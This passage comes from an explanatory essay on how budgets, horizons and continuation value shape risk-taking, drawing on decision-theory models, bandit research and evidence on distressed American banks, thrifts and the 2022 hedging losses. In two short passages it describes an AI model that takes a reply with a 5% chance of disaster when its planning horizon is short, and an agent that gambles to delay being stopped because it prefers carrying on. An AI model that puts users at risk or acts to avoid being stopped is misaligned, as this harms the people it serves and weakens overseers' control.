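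The two mechanisms combine when a firm already owes more than it owns. Suppose the bank's assets fall to $90 million while its deposits stay at $95 million. Steady loans now leave the shareholders with nothing, so they gain from any gamble that could lift the assets above $95 million. Even an equal chance of $100 million or $40 million, which loses $20 million on average, is worth $2.5 million to them. The same gamble raises the insurer's average cost from $5 million to $27.5 million. The deposits act as a requirement, except that the shareholders also benefit from every dollar above it. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*.

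Fred Smith may have been in a similar position in Las Vegas. If Federal Express was about to fail with debts greater than its assets, the $5,000 he bet was money that its creditors would otherwise have recovered.

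## When a future worth keeping makes an agent cautious

Fred Smith reasoned that he had little to lose in Las Vegas, because Federal Express would stop flying on Monday anyway. If the company could have kept flying on its last $5,000, losing that money at blackjack would also have cost it all its later profits. An agent's *continuation value* is what it expects to gain in future if it can carry on. Limited liability protects an agent from debts it can't pay, but not from losing this value, so an agent with good prospects may be very careful with its last few dollars.

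### Payoffs now and payoffs later

Jarne Ornia and colleagues combine both influences in one equation. Let v(b, t) be what their agent expects to gain from round t onwards if it has a budget of b. Then

v(b, t) = average of max(−b, R) + Σ P(b′) v(b′, t + 1).

The average is the clipped payoff from the current round, where R is the gain or loss. The sum covers every positive budget b′ the agent might have after the round, and P(b′) is the probability of ending with b′. The agent chooses the option with the highest total. Clipping makes gambles more attractive, while the sum usually favours safe options because an agent that goes broke gets nothing from later rounds.

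The coin game shows how the balance shifts. In each round, the agent chooses between a certain $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. We can solve the game by *backward induction*, working out the last round first and using the answers to solve the round before it. The table gives the agent's expected final money for each choice, assuming it makes the best choices afterwards.

| Rounds left | Money now | Takes the certain $1 | Flips the coin |
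|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $5.50 |
| 1 | $3 | $4 | $6.50 |
| 1 | $12 | $13 | $12 |
| 1 | $21 | $22 | $21 |
| 2 | $2 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| 2 | $11 | $13 | $13.75 |
| 3 | $1 | $6.50 | $6.875 |

With one round left and $1, flipping the coin leaves the agent with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. With two rounds left and $11, flipping leads to either $21, which is then worth $22, or $1, which is then worth $5.50. The average is $13.75, compared with $13 for taking the certain dollar. With three rounds left and $1, flipping gives the agent a 50% chance of having $11 with two rounds to go, which is worth half of $13.75, or $6.875. Taking the certain dollar leads to $2 with two rounds to go, which is worth $6.50. The agent should therefore flip the coin, even though the best plan leaves it with nothing five times in eight.

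For an agent that starts with $1, we can also split the value of each choice into immediate and future gains.

| Rounds left | Coin: now + later | Certain $1: now + later | Final money, coin first | Final money, certain $1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 + 0 | 1 + 0 | $5.50 | $2 |
| 2 | 4.50 + 0.50 | 1 + 4 | $6 | $6 |
| 3 | 4.50 + 1.375 | 1 + 4.50 | $6.875 | $6.50 |
| 10 | 4.50 + 4.50 | 1 + 9 | $10 | $11 |

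The coin gains $3.50 more on average than the certain dollar in the current round. With ten rounds left, it also costs the agent $4.50 in later rounds, because half the time the agent misses nine rounds that would have paid at least $1 each. The agent does better by taking the certain dollar every time, which leaves it with $11. By the last round it has $10, which is too much for limited liability to make the coin worthwhile.

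Starting from $1, the coin is strictly better with one, three or five rounds left, and the certain dollar is strictly better with nine or more. The choices tie with two, four, six, seven or eight. Having more money can also make the agent less cautious. With two rounds left, it should play safe if it has $10 but flip the coin if it has $11. A loss would end the game for the agent with $10. The coin is attractive to the agent with $11 because a loss would still leave it $1 and another round, in which it could gamble again and pass most of a loss on to other people.

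### How large a budget, and how long a horizon

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral and chooses the option with the highest average reward. A budget equal to the largest possible loss times the number of rounds left is always enough, because the agent then can't go broke before the last round is over. This amount falls as the end approaches.

At a small budget, the agent should choose the option most likely to get it through the current round if

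s ≥ (g + v₁ − v₀)/v₁.

Here s is the extra chance of survival from choosing this option, and g is the immediate clipped payoff the agent gives up by choosing it. The highest and lowest values of the later rounds, across all budgets above zero, are v₁ and v₀. For an agent with $1 and ten rounds left in the coin game, s is 0.5 and g is 3.5. The nine later rounds are worth between $9 and $9.75, depending on the budget, so the right-hand side is about 0.44. Since s is larger, the agent should play safe. With three rounds left, the two later rounds are worth between $2 and $5, so the right-hand side is 1.3, which s can't reach because a difference in survival chances is at most 1.

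As the horizon lengthens, v₁ grows, while the gap between v₁ and v₀ often grows more slowly because an agent that starts out poor has time to catch up. Even a small improvement in the chance of survival can then justify caution. A companion theorem gives a similar condition under which the agent chooses the option with the best chance of surviving to the end of the game.

By contrast, an agent near the end of the game is risk-seeking if its budget is so small that any loss would ruin it. The researchers use "risk-seeking" to mean that the agent ignores how bad the bad outcomes are, not that it prefers more variance.

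The horizon needed to make an agent cautious depends on the gamble. In the coin game, where a poor agent risks a 50% chance of ruin, nine rounds are enough. The AI assistant described earlier needs between 100 and 200 remaining replies before it stops choosing the extremely detailed reply, which has a 5% chance of disaster. It needs a longer horizon because a 5% chance of losing the future deters an agent only if that future is worth a great deal.

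An agent's caution also depends on how far ahead it plans, which may be less than the length of the task. Planning further ahead takes more computation, so a designer may build an assistant that considers only the next few replies. The assistant could then take risks with a user who hopes to rely on it for years.

### Rents that end when the agent is stopped

Many agents can adjust their risk continuously instead of choosing between two options. Pegoraro (2024), in *Risk Aversion with Nothing to Lose*, models a risk-neutral decision-maker who chooses how volatile some quantity will be and loses her position if it falls below a threshold. Under conditions Pegoraro identifies, she minimises volatility near the threshold despite a short-run incentive to gamble for resurrection. These conditions give her a reason to protect *economic rents*, meaning income above what she could earn elsewhere.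 Pegoraro shows that they hold in a wide range of seemingly unrelated models, and also gives conditions under which she becomes risk-seeking.

A simple example shows how rents can outweigh even a direct reward for gambling. Suppose a manager earns a salary of c a year, plus a bonus of kσ², where σ² is the yearly variance of the firm's reserves. On average, the reserves neither rise nor fall. If they reach zero, the firm closes and she receives severance pay of K. She discounts future income at a rate of r a year. The value of her position, V, then satisfies

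rV = c + σ²(k + V″/2),

where V″ is the curvature of V when we plot it against the firm's reserves. She chooses σ² to make the right-hand side as large as possible, so she wants high variance if the bracket is positive and low variance if it is negative. Rearranging the equation shows that the bracket has the same sign as rV − c. She therefore plays safe when V is below c/r, which is what her salary would be worth if it lasted for ever, and gambles when V is above it.

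When the firm is about to close, V is close to K, so she is cautious near closure if her severance pay is less than c/r, however large the bonus for variance is. If her severance pay is more than c/r, she gambles at every level of reserves.

Suppose her salary is $100,000 and her discount rate is 5%, which makes c/r $2 million. She can choose steady investments, which have a standard deviation of $500,000 a year and earn her a bonus of $50,000, or volatile ones with twice the variance and twice the bonus. With no severance pay, she should choose the steady investments when the firm's reserves are below about $1.5 million and the volatile ones when reserves are above that. This is the reverse of gambling for resurrection. With severance pay of $3 million, she should always choose the volatile investments.

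The bonus doesn't tempt her near closure because doubling the variance makes everything happen twice as fast. She collects the same bonuses before the firm closes, only sooner, but her salary lasts half as long. Getting the bonuses sooner is worth something when closure is years away, but very little when it is near.

Drechsler (2010), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, finds a similar pattern for fund managers who earn performance fees only on gains above the fund's previous peak. Losses make these managers more cautious if their outside options are poor, their investors are strict about terminating them, or their management fees are high. Otherwise, losses make them gamble. In our example, the salary resembles the management fee and the severance pay resembles the outside option. The result also fits Curello and colleagues' theorem that a fallback makes an agent less risk-averse.

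A manager might also respond to losses by leaving. Drechsler shows that this is never the best choice for a manager who can take unlimited risk, presumably because a large enough gamble always offers some chance of recovery. If investors limit the risk, leaving after losses can be the best choice.

### The value of a bank's charter

A bank needs a charter, or licence, to take deposits. If it faces little competition, it can expect to earn more than its shareholders could earn elsewhere, but only while it stays open. Economists call the value of these future profits *charter value*. Michael Keeley proposed in his 1990 article *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that growing competition had reduced American banks' charter values and so given them more reason to take risks.

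Suppose the bank in the earlier example, with $100 million in assets and $95 million in insured deposits, also has a charter, which the shareholders lose if the bank can't repay its depositors. The shareholders' average payoffs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Loans | Final assets | Chance of failure | No charter value | Charter worth 10 | Charter worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 0% | 5 | 15 | 25 |
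| Risky | 80 or 120 | 50% | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Risky and loss-making | 80 or 110 | 50% | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |

The shareholders prefer the steady loans to the loss-making ones if the charter is worth more than $5 million, but it must be worth more than $15 million for them to also prefer the steady loans to the risky ones that break even on average. A charter worth between $5 million and $15 million can therefore prevent the most wasteful gambles and still leave the deposit insurer exposed to others.

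Once a bank has lost too much, a valuable charter encourages its shareholders to gamble instead of being cautious. Suppose the bank's assets have fallen to $90 million, as in the earlier example, and regulators will close it if it can't repay its depositors. Steady loans then lead to certain failure, while the gamble, with its equal chance of finishing with $100 million or $40 million, gives the shareholders a 50% chance of keeping the charter. A $20 million charter therefore raises the gamble's value to them from $2.5 million to $12.5 million. If regulators let the bank stay open despite its losses, however, steady loans might preserve the charter, and the shareholders would again have a reason for caution.

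### When caution cannot save the future

In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) finds the same reversal without limited liability. The agent is risk-neutral, bears every loss in full and incurs an additional penalty if it fails. Chen compares environments where both of the agent's options make it richer on average with environments where both make it poorer.

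In one growing environment, the agent can gain 1 unit for certain or take a gamble with a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 units on average, but the agent refuses it at the 30 budget levels nearest to failure, where a single loss would be fatal. At those levels, it takes the certain gain until its budget is large enough to survive a loss.

In one declining environment, the agent must either lose 16 units for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50. The gamble loses 18 on average, so the certain loss looks better. But at the 16 levels nearest to failure, the certain loss would make the agent fail immediately, so it gambles. The agent will eventually fail whatever it does, but winning the gamble delays the penalty for failure. Because the agent discounts the future, a later penalty counts for less. Chen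 tested 69 declining environments, and in all of them the agent gambled at the levels nearest to failure.

This last result depends on the penalty for failure. In the example the penalty is 100,000 units, so delaying it by even one round is worth a lot. Without it, the agent would accept the certain loss of 16, because the gamble would lose 18 on average and winning would only let the agent stay around to lose more. Poor prospects therefore justify a desperate gamble only if the agent also prefers carrying on to being stopped.

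Continuation value can also make an agent look loss-averse. In the growing environment, when the agent is far from failure, losing 30 units reduces its future value about 2.2 times as much as winning 24 increases it. The difference between 30 and 24 explains little of this, because Chen's formula gives a ratio of about 2.1 even for equal gains and losses. These ratios are close to the two-to-one ratio that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Chen doesn't claim to explain human behaviour, but someone who saw only the agent's future values could easily conclude that it was loss-averse.

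### Agents that don't know the odds

All these agents know their odds. An agent that doesn't must try its options to learn which is best, and with a small budget, a wrong choice can leave it with nothing and end the game. Perotto and colleagues posed this *survival bandit* problem in 2019 as an open question in machine learning. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama gave the first answers in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022).

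One of their examples is a trial of two medicines. An ordinary bandit algorithm would give both medicines to many patients early and then concentrate on the better one. But an ethics committee may stop the trial if the early results are too poor. The researchers conclude that a successful strategy must first favour whichever medicine seems good, then experiment once it has a reserve of good results, and finally concentrate on the better one.

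Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its *regret*, the reward it loses by not knowing the best option from the start. Riou and colleagues prove that no algorithm for the survival problem can guarantee that its regret per round will shrink towards zero as the game gets longer, as a good algorithm's does in the ordinary problem.

Suppose an agent has $1 and can choose between two machines, each of which wins or loses $1 per round. One machine wins 60% of the time and the other 40%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it knew, it would have a 33% chance of never going broke. If it picks a machine at random for the first round and then learns for free which is better, its chance is 28%, a drop of more than 5 percentage points. Going broke also ends its future winnings, so the expected loss from not knowing in that first round grows in proportion to the length of the game. If the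 agent always tried the left-hand machine first, it would do better when that machine was the good one and worse when it wasn't.

The researchers therefore look for *Pareto-optimal* strategies, which no other strategy can beat in one situation without doing worse in another. Others have tested practical methods. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023), for instance, evaluates its algorithm by the share of runs that avoid ruin and the budget it accumulates.

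The problem is much easier if one option never loses. In the coin game, an agent that didn't know the coin's odds could save up guaranteed dollars before its first flip. Riou and colleagues point out that most of the situations they have in mind offer no such option. A large budget also helps, because the agent can make mistakes while it learns without running out.

When an agent doesn't know the odds, its behaviour is harder to interpret. An agent that is low on funds may stick to a mediocre option because testing another could ruin it, which looks like a preference for safety. It may also gamble unknowingly by trying an unfamiliar option that turns out to be dangerous.

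### What budget, horizon and continuation value predict together

We can reduce much of this to one comparison. Let G be what the agent gains immediately, on average, by gambling instead of playing safe, after clipping. Let s be the amount by which gambling raises its chance of being stopped, and C its continuation value. It should gamble if

G > sC.

For the agent with $1 in the coin game, G is 3.5 and s is 0.5, so it should gamble if the later rounds are worth less than $7. With eight rounds left, the seven later rounds are worth almost exactly that, and the two choices tie. For the bank with $100 million in assets, G is $7.5 million and s is again 0.5, so the threshold for the charter is $15 million. For the bank with $90 million, gambling lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 50%, so s is negative and a larger C favours the gamble.

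The comparison is exact only if C is the same whatever budget the agent has after the current round. For example, an agent with $11 and two rounds left in the coin game would go wrong by relying on it, because the last round is worth more to the agent after losing the first flip than after winning it. With that qualification, an agent that maximises its expected reward should behave as follows.

| Budget | Future if the agent carries on | Would playing safe keep it going? | Prediction |
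|---|---|---|---|
| Large compared with possible losses | Any | Yes | Chooses the highest average reward |
| Small | Long or valuable | Yes | Plays safe, even for a lower average reward |
| Small | Short or worth little | Yes | Gambles if others bear enough of the loss |
| Small | Valuable | No | Gambles, and more readily the more valuable the future is |

A small budget appears in three of the four rows, so being close to its limit isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. A study that pools struggling banks that could still recover with banks that will fail without a lucky win might find no average effect of distress on risk-taking, even if every bank responded as the table predicts. A better test would keep the budget fixed and change the horizon or the continuation value. A longer or more valuable future should make an agent more cautious if playing safe would keep it going, but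 a more valuable future should make it bolder if playing safe would only lead to failure.

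## What distressed banks do

Gambling for resurrection became the standard account of troubled banks largely because of the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts. Thrifts lent most of their deposits as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages, and many came to owe more than they owned. Regulators let many of these insolvent thrifts stay open. Depositors had little reason to leave because the government insured their savings, and the government bore the losses when thrifts failed.

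Economists already had a theory for this. The shareholders of an insolvent thrift, like those of the bank with $90 million in assets and $95 million in deposits, could gain only by gambling. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) list several nicknames for the idea: "gambling on resurrection", "heads I win, tails I break even" and "fourth-quarter football", presumably after the desperate long passes a losing team throws late in a game. Some of the thrifts' behaviour seemed to fit the theory. Benston and Kaufman (1997) described "zombie" thrifts that paid depositors more than the market rate and charged borrowers less, which made it hard for solvent competitors to earn a profit.

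In 1991 Congress passed a law based on this theory that introduced *prompt corrective action*, a set of restrictions that apply when a bank's capital falls too low. The bank can't pay dividends or take deposits through brokers, and it must have a plan to rebuild its capital. Regulators were meant to restrain or close a weak bank before its owners had much reason to gamble.

### Gambling and looting

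Akerlof and Romer did not think gambling could explain what many thrifts did. A lender who gambles on a risky loan still wants the borrower to repay it. But many thrifts kept no proper records of their loans and did not check what applicants told them, and some did not even have borrowers fill in an application. Akerlof and Romer concluded that the owners of these thrifts were taking money out and leaving the government to repay the depositors, which they call *looting*.

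Their basic model compares the true value of a thrift with the most its owner can take out. Suppose a thrift is worth $5 million. If the rules let the owner take out only $4 million, he does best to run it well. If poor accounting lets him take out $8 million, he does best to take it all and let the thrift default, which costs the insurer $3 million.

Once the owner plans to default, the thrift's future earnings are worth nothing to him, because they will go to its creditors. He will therefore accept a deal that lets him take out another $1 million now, even if it destroys $20 million of the thrift's value. He leaves with $9 million, and the insurer's loss rises from $3 million to $24 million. Looting can therefore cost society far more than the looters gain.

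Deals between a thrift and its owner were one way to do this. In 1988, the Southmark Corporation traded a group of companies to San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a thrift it owned, for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the trade. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

A looter doesn't have to be risk-seeking, since he can take the money with certainty. Akerlof and Romer remark that risky strategies "were only for the timid" when looting was so easy and prosecution so unlikely. But a thrift that grows quickly on insured deposits and then collapses could have been owned by a looter or a gambler. Careless paperwork suggests looting, though it may also be a sign of incompetence.

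Looting also depended on who controlled the thrift. Regulators prohibited concentrated ownership until the 1980s, when they began allowing a single person or company to own a thrift. Where ownership remained widely spread, managers often wanted to protect their jobs and reputations. Akerlof and Romer say these thrifts did not loot, even though looting would have made their shareholders much more money.

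### What the average distressed bank does

The thrifts were an extreme case. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) tests whether ordinary commercial banks also take more risk when they are in trouble. It uses about 740,000 of the quarterly reports that all American commercial banks must file, covering 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. Each period includes a crisis, which the paper dates to 1988–1990 and 2009–2011. In the first crisis 1,351 banks and thrifts failed, and in the second 362 did. The study's sample excludes thrifts, however, so its results don't show whether thrifts gambled.

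The researchers count a bank as distressed in a given quarter if its equity ratio and its *Z-score* are both in the bottom tenth for the period. The equity ratio is book equity divided by assets, and its cutoff was about 6% in the first period and 7.7% in the second. The Z-score is the bank's average return on assets plus its equity ratio, divided by the standard deviation of its return. For example, a bank with an average return of 0.1%, an equity ratio of 5.9% and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a Z-score of 12, which means its return would have to fall 12 standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. If we treat zero equity as the requirement, the Z-score is the z from the bird model with its sign reversed, so a higher score is safer.

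Only 3–4% of the reports met both conditions. A distressed bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than a similar bank that wasn't distressed, while the failure rate among all banks was about 2%.

Distressed banks were losing about 7% of their equity each quarter on average. At that rate, a bank that did nothing would lose about a quarter of its equity in a year. Instead, outside a crisis, their equity ratios rose by about 0.8 percentage points over the next year relative to other banks' ratios. This is a large change for banks whose ratios averaged 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second.

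The banks did this partly by shrinking. The table shows the difference between distressed banks and other banks in the one-year change in each item in 1985–1994.

| Item | Difference at distressed banks |
|---|---|
| Total assets | −8.3% |
| Loans | −8.9% |
| Deposits | −9.3% |
| Other liabilities | −18.5% |
| Branches | −3.4% |
| Employees | −7.1% |
| Dividends | −25.5% |
| Common stock | +1.9% |

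If a bank with an equity ratio of 4.3% keeps its equity constant and shrinks its assets by 8.3%, the ratio rises to 4.7%. So shrinking can account for about half of the improvement, but only if the bank replaces the equity it is losing. For banks with a parent company, the parent was the main source of new equity. Distressed banks also lowered their deposit rates, by only 0.026 percentage points, but Benston and Kaufman described the opposite among thrifts.

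The results for 2005–2014 were similar outside the crisis. During the crisis, distressed banks shrank their assets even more, by 10.2%. Their equity ratios rose by about 0.8 points if they received capital from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the government bailout that began in 2008, but by only about 0.3 points if they received no government capital. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that banks without TARP capital struggled to raise money because investors thought regulators were more likely to close them.

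Most measures of risk fell too. In the first period, the Z-scores of distressed banks more than doubled within a year, their earnings became steadier, and a larger share of their loans was being repaid on time. In the second period, Z-scores rose again and banks held fewer assets that regulators consider risky, but the share of loans being repaid on time did not clearly improve. Distressed banks also lent less to their own executives, which is some evidence against looting.

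Some of this improvement could have happened without any decision to be careful. The Z-score uses four quarters of returns, so one terrible quarter can put a bank in the bottom tenth, and a year later that quarter no longer counts. A bank can also raise its share of performing loans by writing off the bad ones. But most of the risk measures kept improving in the second year after a bank became distressed, which a rebound doesn't explain as well. The fall in dividends and the new equity are even stronger evidence of deliberate caution, because both require someone to decide to put money into the bank or leave it there.

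### What the 1991 law changed

Distressed banks were already rebuilding their equity before the 1991 law, which suggests that gambling was not common even then. In the years up to 1991, their equity ratios rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points a year more than those of other banks. The increase became more than 50% larger after Congress passed the law, as we would expect if banks wanted to avoid the new restrictions.

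But this larger effect had disappeared by 2005–2014, although the law was still in force, and Ben-David and colleagues don't know why. The law may not have caused all of the improvement, because other things also changed after 1991, including the end of the crisis. The researchers found no further change after the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis.

Prompt corrective action doesn't explain the main result either. When the researchers dropped the banks subject to its restrictions, the remaining distressed banks still reduced their leverage (debt relative to equity). An earlier version of the study, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, took the similarity between the two periods as a sign that economic forces beyond formal regulation push managers to be careful. Those forces could include charter value, nervous customers and the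 managers' careers.

### Banks that went on to fail

The one-year results include only banks that survived the year, so they could be skewed toward careful banks if most of those that gambled failed. Ben-David and colleagues checked this by looking one quarter ahead instead of four, which gives banks much less time to fail. The results were noisier, but the equity ratio rose at about the same yearly rate.

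In the quarters before failure, the banks that failed generally cut their assets, liabilities and staff even faster than distressed banks that survived. They also cut their dividends to zero. Their leverage still rose sharply, because they were making large losses and most did not raise new equity. Rising leverage in a failing bank is therefore not good evidence that its owners wanted more risk.

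One result from 1985–1994 does fit the gambling story. Distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived. The banks that failed may have wanted the money for risky loans, but they may also have had to pay more to keep depositors who were losing confidence in them.

Data from a much longer period suggest that failing banks often take their biggest risks well before they are in distress. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Like the study by Ben-David and colleagues, it leaves out thrifts. On average, a failing bank's assets grew by 34% after inflation between ten and three years before failure, mostly through lending, and then shrank in the last two years. Bad loans mounted after the growth, and in the modern part of the sample the equity ratio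 fell by 8 percentage points as the bank approached failure.

This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that banks become reckless because they are near a limit. Banks did much of their dangerous lending while they still looked healthy, perhaps because bankers were too optimistic about their borrowers. Limited liability could have encouraged this lending, but the banks weren't gambling to save themselves, because they weren't yet failing.

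Deposit insurance may still have kept some failing banks open longer. In the modern sample, insured deposits flowed into failing banks during their last five years, while before deposit insurance, depositors typically withdrew money shortly before a bank failed. The inflow shows that insured depositors weren't restraining these banks, but it doesn't show whether the banks used the money to cover losses or to make new gambles.

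### The hedges of 2022

The best recent evidence for gambling comes from 2022, when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply and American banks' bonds and loans lost about $2 trillion in value. A bank can protect itself against such losses with an *interest-rate swap*, in which it pays a fixed rate and receives a variable one, so it gains on the swap when rates rise.

Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, found that swaps covered only about 6% of the assets in the banking system, and that the banks with the most fragile funding reduced their hedging during 2022. These banks relied heavily on deposits too large to be fully insured, which depositors are quick to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. One might expect such banks to hedge more, since further losses could set off a run.

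Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, was the most striking case. It had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4% a year later. Over the same year, the duration of its assets rose from 3.7 to 5.6 years. Duration is roughly the percentage of their value that assets lose when interest rates rise by one percentage point, so the same rate rise would cost the bank about 50% more than it would have a year earlier.

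Selling hedges that had risen in value let a bank report a profit immediately. If interest rates then fell, shareholders would keep the gains on the bonds, but if rates kept rising and the bank failed, its creditors and the deposit insurer would bear much of the loss. These are the payoffs of a gamble for resurrection, but we can't observe the motive. In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, which absorbed the earlier paper, Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) only "speculate" that some vulnerable banks were gambling.

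Banks also kept losses out of their accounts. A bank must normally report bonds at market value if it might sell them. If it declares that it will hold them until they mature, it can report them at roughly what it paid. In 2021 and 2022, banks moved nearly $1 trillion of bonds into this *held-to-maturity* category and so avoided reporting an estimated $175 billion of losses. By autumn 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had $16 billion of unreported losses on such bonds, as much as its entire core capital.

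The banks least able to hold bonds to maturity were the most likely to reclassify them. Among banks that got less than 20% of their funding from uninsured deposits, 1% reclassified bonds, compared with more than 10% of banks that got over half their funding from uninsured deposits. Reclassifying a bond can give a weak bank more time before investors or regulators intervene, though it doesn't make the bond riskier.

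### Another reading of 2022

In *Underwater*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery (2025) doubt that large banks wanted more risk. They examined individual bonds held by banks with at least $100 billion in assets. In 2021, these banks bought new bonds worth about 20% of their portfolios each quarter. For most of 2022 and 2023, they bought only 3–4% a quarter, and the new bonds had shorter durations. A bank betting on falling interest rates would have bought more bonds, with longer durations.

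Much of the increase in duration happened without the banks buying anything. About 60% of their securities were bonds that borrowers could repay early, mainly mortgage-backed bonds. When interest rates rise, homeowners stop refinancing, so these bonds take longer to pay off and their durations increase. Banks that held more of them in 2019 had larger increases in risk in 2022. Those holdings were unrelated to the usual measures of a bank's incentive to gamble.

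According to the study, accounting rules deterred the banks from selling the bonds or adding hedges by making both costly. When a bank sells a bond for less than its book value, it has to report the loss in its income. In one comparison, the odds that a bank would sell a bond were about three times as high for bonds trading near book value as for bonds trading below it, and more than eight times as high for bonds trading above book value. Banks were more reluctant to sell at a loss if their regulatory capital did not already reflect such losses. For these banks, a sale would have made the loss count against regulatory capital.

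The researchers also found that hedging was hard to adjust. About half of these very large banks had no hedges that qualified for favourable accounting treatment, and banks that didn't hedge in one quarter rarely started in the next, which suggests that setting up a hedging programme is expensive. Hedges of held-to-maturity bonds don't qualify. Granja and colleagues think the hedging rules matter less. They found that banks with more held-to-maturity bonds did not use fewer swaps, and that most banks could have hedged far more bonds under the existing rules.

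Fuster and colleagues' explanation works well for banks that failed to act, but less well for a bank that removed hedges it already had, since the cost of setting up a programme can't explain dismantling one. A wish to report higher profits might explain it, but a weak bank that takes more risk to look healthy is close to gambling for resurrection.

The two readings also overlap for banks that were near failure. According to a *Fortune* article quoted by Fuster and colleagues, Silicon Valley Bank had already lost about $7 billion on its bonds by March 2022, when it had $16 billion of equity. Selling the bonds would have reduced its risk, but it would also have forced the bank to report a loss of almost half its equity, which might have been enough to bring it down. Because the accounting rules let the bank avoid reporting the loss unless it sold, it faced a choice between a certain loss and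 a gamble. The same rules gave banks with plenty of capital a reason to keep their bonds, but those banks were not gambling for resurrection.

### Bailed-out banks and failing borrowers

A bailout can encourage risk-taking by making shareholders expect another one. Esade's *Risky business* summarises a study by Luca Del Viva, Eero Kasanen, Anthony Saunders and Lenos Trigeorgis of the 22 largest American banks from 1980 to 2014. The researchers examined how closely bank shares resembled lottery tickets, which usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. The resemblance grew after the 2008 bailouts, and the researchers conclude that the bailouts encouraged risk-taking.

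Share prices measure a bank's behavior only indirectly, though. If investors expect the government to prevent the worst losses, the bank's shares will have less downside even if its loans stay the same. The rescued banks were also no longer close to failure, so the finding is more relevant to limited liability than to desperation. Ben-David and colleagues found mixed results for distressed banks that received TARP money. Compared with other distressed banks, their Z-scores rose more and their earnings became steadier, but a smaller share of their loans was performing.

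A bank can also gamble by continuing to lend to a customer likely to fail. Suppose a bank has $3 million of equity and has lent $10 million to a struggling company. If it calls in the loan now, it will get back $6 million, and the $4 million loss will make it insolvent. If it gives the company more time, there is a 20% chance the company will recover and repay everything, and an 80% chance the bank will get back only $3 million.

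| Choice | Average recovered | Shareholders' average equity | Insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the loan | $6 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Give the company more time | $4.4 million | $0.6 million | $3.2 million |

Waiting loses $1.6 million on average, but the shareholders prefer it. Economists call this practice *evergreening* and the borrowers *zombie firms*. Outsiders struggle to detect it because the bank makes no visible new gamble. Its accounts may still show a sound loan and $3 million of equity, and the bank can shrink the rest of its business at the same time.

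Baldursson and Portes found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own shareholders and other large borrowers after markets became turbulent in August 2007. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports more evidence from studies of bank inspections. In Portugal, banks became less likely to refinance zombie firms after inspectors visited. In Italy, banks reclassified more loans as bad after unexpected inspections, and those loans had presumably been bad before the inspectors arrived. Neither result proves that the banks were gambling to survive, because a bank may support a weak borrower for other reasons, such as misplaced optimism.

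### How both bodies of evidence can be right

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their conclusion. Their results describe the average distressed bank, so some banks may have gambled. They observe only the net effect of all the pressures on a bank, so distressed banks might have reduced their risk even more without the incentive to gamble. And they can measure only the risks that appear in a bank's reports.

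Equity ratios can rise on average even if a large minority of distressed banks lower theirs. If four-fifths raised their ratios by 1.2 percentage points and the other fifth lowered theirs by 0.8, the average would rise by 0.8. Banks in similar trouble respond differently. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had fallen sharply and found that about a third recovered. Those that recovered had cut credit to their riskiest borrowers.

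The definition of distress also matters. Most of the banks that Ben-David and colleagues call distressed still had equity, and roughly four in five survived the next three years. Only a small part of the sample, therefore, consists of banks that only a lucky win could save, which have the most reason to gamble. It is harder to explain this way why failing banks also shrank, though regulators may have largely forced them to.

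Hidden risk could explain some of the disagreement. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen studied banks listed on American stock exchanges and concluded that those whose share prices had slumped tended to gamble. Share prices can fall before a bank reports its losses, so the banks that look distressed by share price may differ from those that look distressed by book equity. When Ben-David and colleagues used market values to identify distress, they no longer found a statistically significant rise in equity ratios. They still think it unlikely that the average distressed bank was secretly adding risk while reducing the risks they could see, because it would have had to hide the added risk from its trading partners too.

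Managers and shareholders may also want different things. A shareholder with many investments can absorb the loss of one bank, but the bank's chief executive may lose a job and a reputation. In 1990, Saunders, Strock and Travlos found that American banks controlled by shareholders took more risk than those controlled by managers. This could explain why an owner-run thrift would behave differently from a typical commercial bank. However, Ben-David and colleagues found little difference between publicly traded and private distressed banks, although public banks tend to have more diversified shareholders. Public and private banks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only a weak test of whether control affects risk-taking.

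Finally, supervisors influence what a distressed bank does, so a bank that cuts its dividend and shrinks may be following their orders. Correia and colleagues used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that supervisors more than doubled the frequency and length of their examinations as a bank approached failure. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been subject to a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of the others. Supervisors applied prompt corrective action to only about a quarter of failing banks, possibly because its formal requirements are strict. They also made banks correct their accounts, and these corrections explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' reported capital over their last five years.

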